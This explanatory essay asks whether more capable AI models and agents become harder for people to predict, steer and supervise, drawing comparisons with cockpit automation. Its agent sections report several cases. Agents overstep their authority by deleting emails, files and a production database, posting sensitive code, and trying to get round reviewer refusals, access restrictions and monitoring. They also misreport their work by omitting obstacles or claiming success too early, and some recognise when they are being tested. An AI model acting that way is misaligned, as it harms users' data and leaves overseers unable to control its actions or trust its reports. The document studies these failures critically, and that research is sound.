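People can work around a model's failures if they can predict where it will fail. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for predictable failures in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4. They tested the models on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and surveyed people on how hard they expected the questions to be.

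The models failed more often on questions that people expected to be hard, but they also failed on easy ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. Science was the only area where it got almost everything right up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues say this can baffle users, because a model that can add 50-digit numbers might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then get it right when the user types the same sum with a plus sign.

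Larger models and models trained to follow instructions also left fewer questions unanswered. To track this, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model that didn't give the right answer gave a wrong one:

*share of failures that are wrong answers = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + non-answers)*

An older model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and give no answer to the other 30, while a newer model answers 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. The newer model is more accurate, but its user has twice as many wrong answers to catch. In a second survey, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. Errors were rare and easy to spot only in simple additions and some of the anagrams.

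Many of the older models' non-answers, though, were irrelevant text rather than prudent refusals, much like GPT-3's habit of continuing a request instead of fulfilling it. Users can at least see that kind of failure. The newer models were easier to direct because their results depended less on how the user phrased the question, but their mistakes were harder to notice.

Both studies describe models from 2023 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning, and warn that these may behave differently. A model that can pass a sum to a calculator is unlikely to get it wrong, so these particular failures are probably weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. It is less clear whether people have become better at predicting where a model will fail.

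### Do experience and explanations help?

Part of the difficulty may be that people think about models as they would about other people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for a language model too. This assumption is somewhat useful, since the models in Zhou's study did fail more often on harder questions, but it leaves people unprepared for failures on easy ones.

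People also carry their opinion of a model from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who finished one task 10 percentage points more confident in an AI system started the next about 3 to 4 points more confident, even when the tasks were unrelated. A chatbot that corrects grammar well may therefore gain some undeserved trust as a travel planner. This matters more as one product handles more kinds of tasks.

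*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether having a model explain itself helps people predict its answers. The 28 participants made yes-or-no predictions about GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

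People were right more than 80% of the time when the follow-up question changed only a quantity or degree, but when it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. With so few participants, the overall gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the rise in confidence was large. An operator who feels they understand a model after reading its explanations may be no better at predicting it.

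### Reaching an output the model can produce

Directing a model is a different skill from predicting it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, described earlier, Vafa and colleagues gave people five attempts to make an image model reproduce one of its own pictures. The experiment involved 277 people and 554 pictures.

Other people then rated how similar each attempt was to the goal and said whether the fifth attempt was closer than the first. They also judged whether a prompt described the goal better than it described the picture the model made from it. If so, the person had described the goal reasonably well and the model had produced something else. The table shows the results for each model.

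| Image model | Fifth attempt closer than first | First prompt fits goal better than output | Fifth prompt fits goal better than output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| DALL-E 3 | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| Flux-dev | 66% | 48% | 64% |
| Flux-1.1-pro-ultra | 54% | 49% | 55% |
| Ideogram-v2-turbo | 61% | 46% | 70% |
| Photon-flash | 74% | 45% | 56% |
| SD3-large | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| SD3.5-medium | 66% | 64% | 68% |
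| SD3.5-large-turbo | 69% | 56% | 61% |
| SD3.5-large | 63% | 54% | 68% |

On average, people's fifth attempt beat their first only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Much of that improvement may not have come from learning. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of people's improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts.

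The figures have standard errors of about 4 to 7 percentage points, so most differences between models could be due to chance. DALL-E 2 had the lowest similarity ratings and Photon-flash the highest. DALL-E 3 can produce more sophisticated pictures than DALL-E 2 and was no harder to steer. By the fifth attempt, its pictures also matched people's prompts noticeably better. This suggests that a wider range of possible outputs doesn't necessarily make a model harder to direct.

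A smaller test with language models gave similar results. People saw a news headline and a rewritten version of it, and had five attempts to make the model produce the rewrite. They couldn't use words that appeared only in the rewrite, which stopped them from dictating it. Other people rated the results from 1, very unsatisfied, to 4, very satisfied.

| Language model | Average satisfaction | Very satisfied | Last headline closer than first |
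|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.59 | 21% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.48 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.48 | 19% | 42% |

None of the five models stood out, and the newer Gemini model did no better than the older one. Revising the instructions didn't help overall, since the last headline was closer to the goal only 47% of the time. But the ban on certain words made the task harder than most real ones, because someone who knew exactly which headline they wanted would normally type it.

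More recent models haven't removed the problem. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (Virdi and Pu, 2026), people instructed Claude Opus 4.8 to recreate the layout of a simple web page. Their final layouts had an average similarity to the target of 0.749 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Claude Opus 5 gave the instructions instead, the score was about 0.93. Opus 4.8 built the page in both cases, so it could match the target much more closely than it did under human direction.

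People did almost as well as the AI at putting the boxes in the right order, but they were much worse at getting the proportions right, because exact sizes are hard for people to put into words. They spent most of their turns on small adjustments, yet they made only 8.5% of their total progress in the 43 turns in which they only adjusted what was already there. Working step by step wasn't the cause, because Claude Opus 5 ended up with about the same score when the researchers let it mention only four elements at a time.

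Only six people took part, and Virdi and Pu based their scoring formula on human-made layouts, so it may be less accurate for the AI's layouts. Even so, the experiment shows how a capable model can leave its user with a large steerability gap. The person was limited by what they could express, and a better builder model can't entirely overcome that.

### What an upgrade does to old prompts

People learn to phrase requests to suit the model they use. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to those habits when the model changes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3, without saying which, and asked them to make at least ten attempts at matching a target picture. Unlike in Vafa's experiment, the model hadn't made the target picture, so the results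 reflect both what the model could produce and how well people steered it.

People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. Their average similarity score was 0.0164 higher, a modest gain equal to about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again. To find out how much these changes mattered, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 and split the gain in two:

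*total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)*

The better model alone added 0.0084 (the first bracket), and people changing their prompts added 0.0079 (the second). Each accounted for about half of the gain, although the estimate for the prompts is much less certain. The new prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail.

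The old prompts still worked better on the new model than on the old one, but someone who kept using them would have missed about half of the available improvement without knowing it. Jahani and colleagues also cite research showing that prompts that work well with one version of a model can do worse, or fail completely, with the next. A company with saved prompts should therefore retest them after each upgrade, including any instructions it added to correct an older model's weaknesses.

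People in this experiment adapted within 25 minutes, though none was an expert in writing prompts. Participants at every skill level seemed to benefit from changing their prompts, while the better model itself helped the weaker performers most. However, they could immediately compare each result with the target. A lawyer who asks for a contract summary has no target to compare it with, and may take much longer to notice that an old prompt no longer suits the model.

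In the other version of DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before the image model received it, without the participants' knowledge. They still did better than people using DALL-E 2, but the rewriting eliminated 58% of the gain from the upgrade. GPT-4 often added details participants hadn't asked for or slightly changed the meaning of their prompts. Adding a capable language model made the product harder to direct, at least for people who wanted one particular picture. Someone who just wants an attractive image might welcome the extra detail.

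### When the model knows the answer but its user doesn't

Medical advice is a harder test, because the user often doesn't know what a good answer looks like. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or health website.

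When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming conditions.

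| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition came up in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The table shows that information was lost at two points. First, relevant conditions came up less often in conversations than when the models worked alone, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, a relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions people chose for their final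 answers were correct only slightly more often.

The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions alone, but it had the highest rate in conversation. The differences in conversation are within the margin of error, so they don't show that it was the best assistant, but they suggest that the model that scores best on its own isn't necessarily the best to talk to. Tests with simulated users didn't reveal the problem either. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

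The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the users, because the models received a tidy description that doctors had written, whereas users had to decide which parts of it to pass on. Still, people use medical chatbots this way in practice, and a good doctor would ask about the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and say it is unclear whether newer models would help users more or just widen the gap. Asking better questions might help a model recover some of what users leave out, but more medical knowledge alone would not.

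### Stronger and weaker models in people's hands

People using a model can do better than the model does alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) had 112 people answer nine questions about a flight manual of over 400 pages. Their assistants searched the manual for relevant passages and used a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters to write an answer. At every model size, people with the assistant did better than the assistant did alone when given each question once.

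The results probably differed from those of the medical trial because participants could check the assistant's answers. They had the manual open beside the chat, could see which passages the assistant had used, and could rephrase a question that had produced a poor answer. They rated the three model sizes about equally for usability and satisfaction, so users may barely notice a more than twentyfold increase in size.

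*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) found large differences between users. Participants estimated the probability of real events, such as economic and political ones, some with help from one of four models. Ming scored the forecasts by their average squared error, multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7, while the models alone averaged 5.5.

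| How people used the model | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

Weighted by group size, people with AI averaged about 13.5, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. Those who reasoned back and forth did best, and they also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and considering other perspectives. Ming sorted people into these groups after the fact, and two of the groups are tiny, so the study can't show that a different way of working would have improved anyone's forecasts. It also doesn't explain why people who mostly adopted the model's answer did so much worse than the models.

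*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of stronger and weaker models. It randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. People also read a description of their model, which for two-thirds of them deliberately overstated or understated its ability.

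People with stronger models produced better work, regardless of the description they were given. The improvement was clear for the messages and acronyms but didn't appear for the images, which all came from the same image generator. So users did benefit from greater capability in tasks where the model could do much of the writing and people could tell whether they liked the result. But model capability explained only about 7% of the variation in quality, even though the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. GPT-5 also graded the work, and it agreed only modestly with human raters, who agreed with one another no better.

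Morabito and colleagues asked participants what they thought of their model before and after the session. The quality of the work didn't predict how those opinions changed, so the opinions were a poor guide to how much the model had helped. Opinions improved when the model exceeded expectations and when participants felt more confident about working with it. An operator who wants to know whether an upgrade has improved their results would learn more from comparing the work, ideally without knowing which model produced it, than from their opinion of the model.

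People who believed their model was better than it really was also submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording. This would fit the idea that trust leads people to hand over more of the work. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because only people with a weak or middling model could receive an exaggerated description, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

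## Do AI agents surprise their operators as cockpit automation did?

An AI agent may send an email or delete a file before its operator looks, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice can read the answer before acting on it. The agent's operator is in much the same position as a pilot watching an autopilot. Most studies of agents measure whether an agent does things its operator didn't authorise, which is narrower than whether it surprises the operator.

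### How often do agents exceed their authority?

In one test, a user asked an agent to find out why a program wouldn't compile and allowed it to consult a programmers' forum. The agent found the fix, but it also posted a reply containing sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. A benchmark that checked only the fix would count this run as a success.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents for this kind of overstepping in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each task specified the user's instruction, the results that count as finishing the job, and the actions that count as overstepping. An agent could always finish without overstepping, but no technical barrier prevented it from overstepping. A simulated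 user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered a warning.

The researchers ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That claim is too strong for ordinary work, because they built the tasks from cases that had already gone wrong and added pressures such as a vague instruction or a tempting file nearby. But the test may understate the problem in other ways, because it counts only actions the researchers listed in advance and limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns, which is too short to show failures that develop over a long job.

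Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as an ambiguous request, than when somebody had planted malicious instructions. The rates were 23.5% and 17.6% across 87 matched pairs of tasks. Developers test heavily for resistance to planted instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the four models, withstood 96.23% of such attacks in OpenAI's own tests. The difference between the two rates fits the argument that developers improve what they measure.

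### Do stronger models overstep less?

The table shows how often each of the four models finished its tasks, and how often it overstepped at each level of effort.

| Model | Tasks finished | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

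Across the 24 combinations, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between finishing tasks and overstepping. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) concludes from this that a more capable agent is no more obedient, but the test can't really support that. Three of the models finished about 95% of their tasks, so the completion rate hardly separates them, and the fourth often lost marks by exploring until it ran out of turns. The test also included only one model from each developer, so it can't compare an older model with its successor. The results do show that agents almost equally good at finishing a job can differ widely in how often they overstep.

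More reasoning reduced overstepping in GPT-5.6 Sol but increased it in Claude Sonnet 5. With the three harnesses taken together, neither change is likely to be due to chance. The harness also mattered, since with the same weights GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

A single good run doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good, either. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination, agents finished without overstepping in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases.

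OpenAI has published the comparison that this study lacks, between GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra. Lower figures are better.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Unwanted outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
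| The same, with rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Less serious flags in the same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. Under the approval rules in the fourth row, a model is supposed to pause before actions such as certain purchases or messages. The rules more than halved Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes, but Astra's rate was lower without them than Sol's was with them.

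The simulated coding tasks come closest to measuring surprise. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both models produce it while another AI model imitated the tools. A monitor flagged bad behaviour and counted it as serious if a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate it and would strongly object to it. This is close to the definition of an automation surprise, but it leaves out harmless cases. Serious cases included deleting data from cloud storage without asking and switching off a monitoring system. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34. However, Astra's reasoning drew more flags than Sol's for searching for passwords and other credentials.

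This is good evidence that a more capable model can surprise its operators less on the same tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and Astra's has become harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's lapses. Astra also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such signs made little difference. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. The simulation covers one step at a time, so it can't show how small departures build up over a day's work.

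### Can operators rely on an agent's report?

Someone who delegates a long job depends heavily on the agent's final report. Astra's reports also improved on Sol's. When OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a search tool and made the tool unavailable, Astra failed to mention the problem a tenth as often as Sol. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Astra made misleading claims about its work a quarter as often.

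The next models partly reversed that improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that when reporting their work, they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about. In its announcement, OpenAI gives a missing file as an example and says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. An operator using the same model in another product might not have those instructions.

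Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than OpenAI about the unchanged scores because he expects alignment to get harder and its tests to become more misleading. He therefore thinks an unchanged score means falling behind. His view depends on a prediction about the tests, so the omissions, which OpenAI measured, are stronger evidence. Anthropic's audit of Claude Fable 5.1, described earlier, similarly found progress on explicit limits and a slight decline on approvals.

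### What programmers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that programmers had with coding agents up to April 2026. To identify failures the programmers noticed, it used an AI model to search for episodes in which they corrected the agent or objected to what it did. It found 16,118 such episodes.

The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, acted on a misreading of the request in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, usually by announcing success too early. Some episodes involved more than one of these failures. Agents also treated questions as permission to act, for example by changing code when the programmer had only asked for an explanation.

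In nine episodes out of ten, the programmer lost time and trust but the software was not damaged. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work. When the conversation showed a fix, the programmer had to push back first in 91% of cases. That figure overstates how often agents need correction, because the researchers found problems by looking for pushback and so would have missed most of the mistakes that agents corrected unprompted. It is also based on only the 9% of episodes where the conversation showed a fix.

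Problems per programmer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of these problems, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share. This shift suggests that agents improved fastest at writing correct code, which a program can test during training. Broken constraints didn't necessarily become more common, because the total fell. The researchers couldn't compare models, so they can't say how much of the change came from capability.

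The sessions also included programmers working in a code editor, where they tend to collaborate closely with the agent, and on the command line, where they tend to delegate broader tasks. Command-line users had fewer than half as many problems per message as editor users. But when an agent damaged something, the damage reached the wider project or an outside service in 39% of command-line cases, compared with 14% in editors. The logs don't show whether the rate of problems was lower on the command line because agents made fewer mistakes there or because programmers who were watching less closely noticed fewer of them.

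### Three incidents

Summer Yue's inbox agent, described at the start, shows how hard it can be to find out why an agent did something. According to SmarterArticles, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails while she was telling it to stop. Yue's posts and screenshot support this part of the story.

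The cause is less certain. Yue believed that the agent lost her instruction when software condensed its history, and SmarterArticles says only that the rule "appears to have fallen out". When she later asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The reply is consistent with her explanation, because her question had just reintroduced the rule.

The second incident comes from a public bug report. It is one of 30 episodes that Yan (2026) reconstructed in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* from reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A user told Gemini CLI to leave recent files alone, show a list of old unused ones, and then delete them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and the user had no backup. Another person pointed out that the instruction had no punctuation and was easy to misunderstand. Yan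 therefore treats the case as both an ambiguous request and a missing confirmation step.

In the third, a coding agent in the program Cursor was doing a routine job on a test system for the company PocketOS. It used an access token issued for managing web addresses, but the token also gave it control over the company's live data. The agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds, according to press reports cited by Wang and colleagues. Afterwards it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. That confession is also generated text, and it doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did.

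Investigators of the Strasbourg crash had flight recordings and wreckage. With agents, the public evidence is often one user's account, sometimes with a log. Yan could confirm the cause in source code for only three of the 30 episodes, and a maintainer confirmed it for one more.

### Where the cockpit comparison fits

One user in Yan's collection had something very like an indirect mode change. A "demo mode", meant for sharing a screen, silently switched off the user's project permissions and automatic checks for three days, while the product's own diagnostic tool reported no problem. The autopilot in the Bangalore crash dropped the pilots' altitude limits in much the same way. If Yue's explanation is right, her case is also similar, because condensing the history took the agent from a state in which it waited for approval to one in which it didn't, and no display showed the change.

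Some agents' actions also went unnoticed for a long time. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in certain folders and expected them to apply to any work there, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited the files another way, so the rules never loaded, and it corrupted a document. The user found out days later, after the damage had spread to the backups. Like the pilots who forgot to update their cruising altitude, this user saw no sign of trouble until the effects appeared somewhere else.

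The closest match to mode confusion comes from the Codex desktop app. Several users had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, yet it refused to carry out deletions they had explicitly authorised. One of them inspected the app's code and found that a hidden setting was overriding the visible one. These users could not tell from the screen which mode was in force, whereas at Strasbourg the display was correct and the pilots most likely misread it.

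In 17 of Yan's 30 episodes, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. Only three episodes involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one of those, the user had written 14 rules forbidding dangerous commands. Gemini CLI listed all of them as active but still deleted a branch of the project twice.

Nobody in the 30 episodes noticed a problem before the agent acted, and 16 people noticed only after it had done damage. But Yan included only episodes with real consequences, which leaves out most people who caught a problem in time, and one researcher chose and coded all the cases. So the collection shows that these mechanisms exist in current products, but not how common they are.

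Wang and colleagues looked at a much larger set of 695 incidents from two public databases. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, such as limited visibility, insufficient control and actions beyond what the user had asked for. All 12 occurred both at low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, and at high autonomy, where the system worked largely alone. The clearest difference was in the time users had to step in. In 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), the user could see a problem but had no real chance to stop it, compared with only six of the 453 low-autonomy incidents.

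Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in these counts, because the databases record what people choose to report. They mainly argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. In the PocketOS case, for example, a better model might not have deleted the database, but a token with narrower permissions would have prevented any model from deleting it.

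In many of these episodes, the agent acted unprompted, its operator understood it poorly, and it gave weak feedback. Woods and Sarter blamed the same combination for surprises in the cockpit. AI agents surprise their operators in the ways cockpit automation did, and this part of the comparison is well supported.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent's operator can ask it what it is about to do and get an answer in ordinary language, which a pilot can't do with an autopilot. The agent can also ask the operator questions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between models, harnesses and subject areas. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since an agent may be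 more likely to ask when a boundary is obvious.

Agents asked the user something in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these they asked only after overstepping. An agent's answers can also be wrong, and GPT-4's explanations, as the last section described, barely improved people's predictions of its behaviour.

Airliners have a fixed set of modes, so a manual can list them all. Some of an agent's settings are also modes, such as whether it needs approval to delete files. But much of its behaviour depends on the wording of a request, the files it happens to read and what it has kept from earlier sessions. No manual could cover every combination of these, and the same agent may behave differently when it does the same job twice. Zhang and colleagues identified 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to overstep, and describe the list as a starting point.

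Agents also change much faster than aircraft. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In those 11 weeks, the company's leading model became more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports. An operator who had learned in September that Astra usually mentioned obstacles would have had to relearn what to expect by the end of November.

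Pilots train for years before they fly an airliner, but anyone can connect an agent to their email in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervising machines studied trained operators of equipment with fixed functions. Most of the people in Yan's episodes were experienced programmers who could read logs and sometimes the source code. Yan suspects that other users would find the same problems harder, which is plausible but untested. Even after training, many pilots with thousands of flight hours still couldn't explain what their aircraft had done.

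Operators of AI agents have one big advantage over pilots, because they can stop an agent halfway through a job, while a pilot can't safely stop a plane in midair. Most of an agent's mistakes are also easy to repair. But a stop command doesn't always leave things in a safe state. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command that discarded its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work in the same files.

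### How fewer errors can become more surprises

An earlier example showed how an operator can miss more failures with a better assistant than with a worse one. A formula makes it possible to separate the effect of extra work from the effect of lighter checking:

*unnoticed errors = number of actions × errors per action × share of errors the operator misses*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an older agent takes 200 actions a week and gets 2% of them wrong. Its operator reads nearly everything it does and misses 25% of the errors. A newer agent gets only 0.5% of its actions wrong, so the operator trusts it with much more work. It takes 2,000 actions a week, and the operator skims the summaries and misses 90% of the errors.

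| | Actions a week | Errors per action | Errors missed | Unnoticed errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 200 | 2% | 25% | 1 |
| Newer agent, same work, less checking | 200 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Newer agent, more work, same checking | 2,000 | 0.5% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Newer agent, more work, less checking | 2,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 9 |

The newer agent is four times as reliable, but its operator misses nine times as many errors. Checking less would not have increased unnoticed errors if the amount of work had stayed the same. With the extra work and lighter checking, the newer agent could get only about one action in 1,800 wrong to keep unnoticed errors at one a week, which would make it 36 times as reliable as the older agent.

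The operator may still be right to accept this, because the newer agent does ten times as much and each of its actions is slightly less likely to contain an unnoticed error. The decision depends mostly on how much harm the errors do, since nine badly named folders a week are a nuisance but nine payments to the wrong supplier could be a disaster.

None of the studies described here counted unnoticed errors over time, so nobody yet knows which row is closest to ordinary use. In OpenAI's figures, Astra drew a little under half as many serious flags as Sol on the same tasks. If that ratio held in everyday work, an operator who checked as carefully as before could give Astra about twice as many tasks as Sol before encountering the same number of serious surprises.

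## How much control can better design and feedback restore?

Researchers can test whether a system's capability alone makes it hard to understand by keeping the system fixed and changing only what its operators see, know or can do. If capability alone is the cause, better displays and controls shouldn't help much. So if operators understand the system far better once they can see what it is doing, capability can't be the only cause.

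### Better signals in the cockpit

Some experiments tested ways to make mode changes harder to miss. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a simulator study by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter with 21 flight instructors. When the automation changed mode by itself, a third of the instructors got only a visual cue, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third got both. Those with only the visual cue noticed 83% of the changes. The other two groups noticed nearly all of them and reacted faster, in one case in about two seconds instead of five.

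In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter adds that vibration helped pilots most when they were busiest and didn't distract them from other tasks. Visual cues at the edge of their vision also helped, but pilots still missed many changes. In *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion*, Spencer (2000) used earlier research to argue for sound cues but didn't test them.

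The instructors knew they had to watch for mode changes, so pilots on ordinary flights would probably miss more of them. The instructors also sometimes missed a vibration on their wrist when they were using that arm. The side of the wrist that vibrated showed which of two kinds of change had happened, but airliners have many more than two modes.

In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) tried to help pilots understand the modes on the MD-11 airliner by replacing their labels with descriptions of what the aircraft was doing, such as "LATE DESCENT". The original labels "PITCH" and "IDLE" could appear together in two different descents. In one, the aircraft had started down late and was speeding up to get back to its planned path. In the other, the planned path was too steep, and the aircraft was holding its speed until the path levelled out.

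The researchers divided 27 MD-11 pilots into three groups. One had the new display and up to two hours of training on how the automation worked, one had only the training, and one had neither. They stopped a simulated flight eight times to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what the display would show next.

| Correct answers | New display and training | Training only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
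| What the aircraft was doing | 83% | 70% | 60% |
| What the display would show next | 91% | 86% | 79% |

Training alone made no statistically significant difference. The pilots with the new display did best even though they had the least experience on the MD-11, an average of 604 hours compared with 1,672 for the group with neither the display nor the training. But their test was easier, because they had to predict one plain label while the others had to predict two technical ones. Also, no group had the new display without the training, so the display may not fully explain the better performance.

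The automation was equally capable for every group in both experiments, so at least some of the pilots' difficulty came from poor feedback. Greater capability still increases the amount of information pilots need from a display, since the MD-11's software used 289 rules to select its targets and modes.

### Finding hidden modes before an accident

Designers can find some of these problems without testing any pilots. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) explains a method through the example of a car's cruise control, which nearly caused Degani to crash.

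Degani had set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator to drive at 60. Ten miles later, he had forgotten the setting. He took his foot off the accelerator on an exit ramp and expected the car to keep slowing down. When its speed fell to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control as the car sped into an intersection with no other cars in it.

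Designers can find hidden modes by listing every state of the machine, what the operator can see in each state, and what each action will do. A hidden mode exists wherever two states look the same to the operator but the same action has different results.

| State of the cruise control | Switch | If the driver releases the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The car keeps slowing |
| On, no speed set | On | The car keeps slowing |
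| On, speed set, driver has braked | On | The car keeps slowing |
| On, speed set, driver is overriding it with the accelerator | On | The car slows to 40, then holds that speed |

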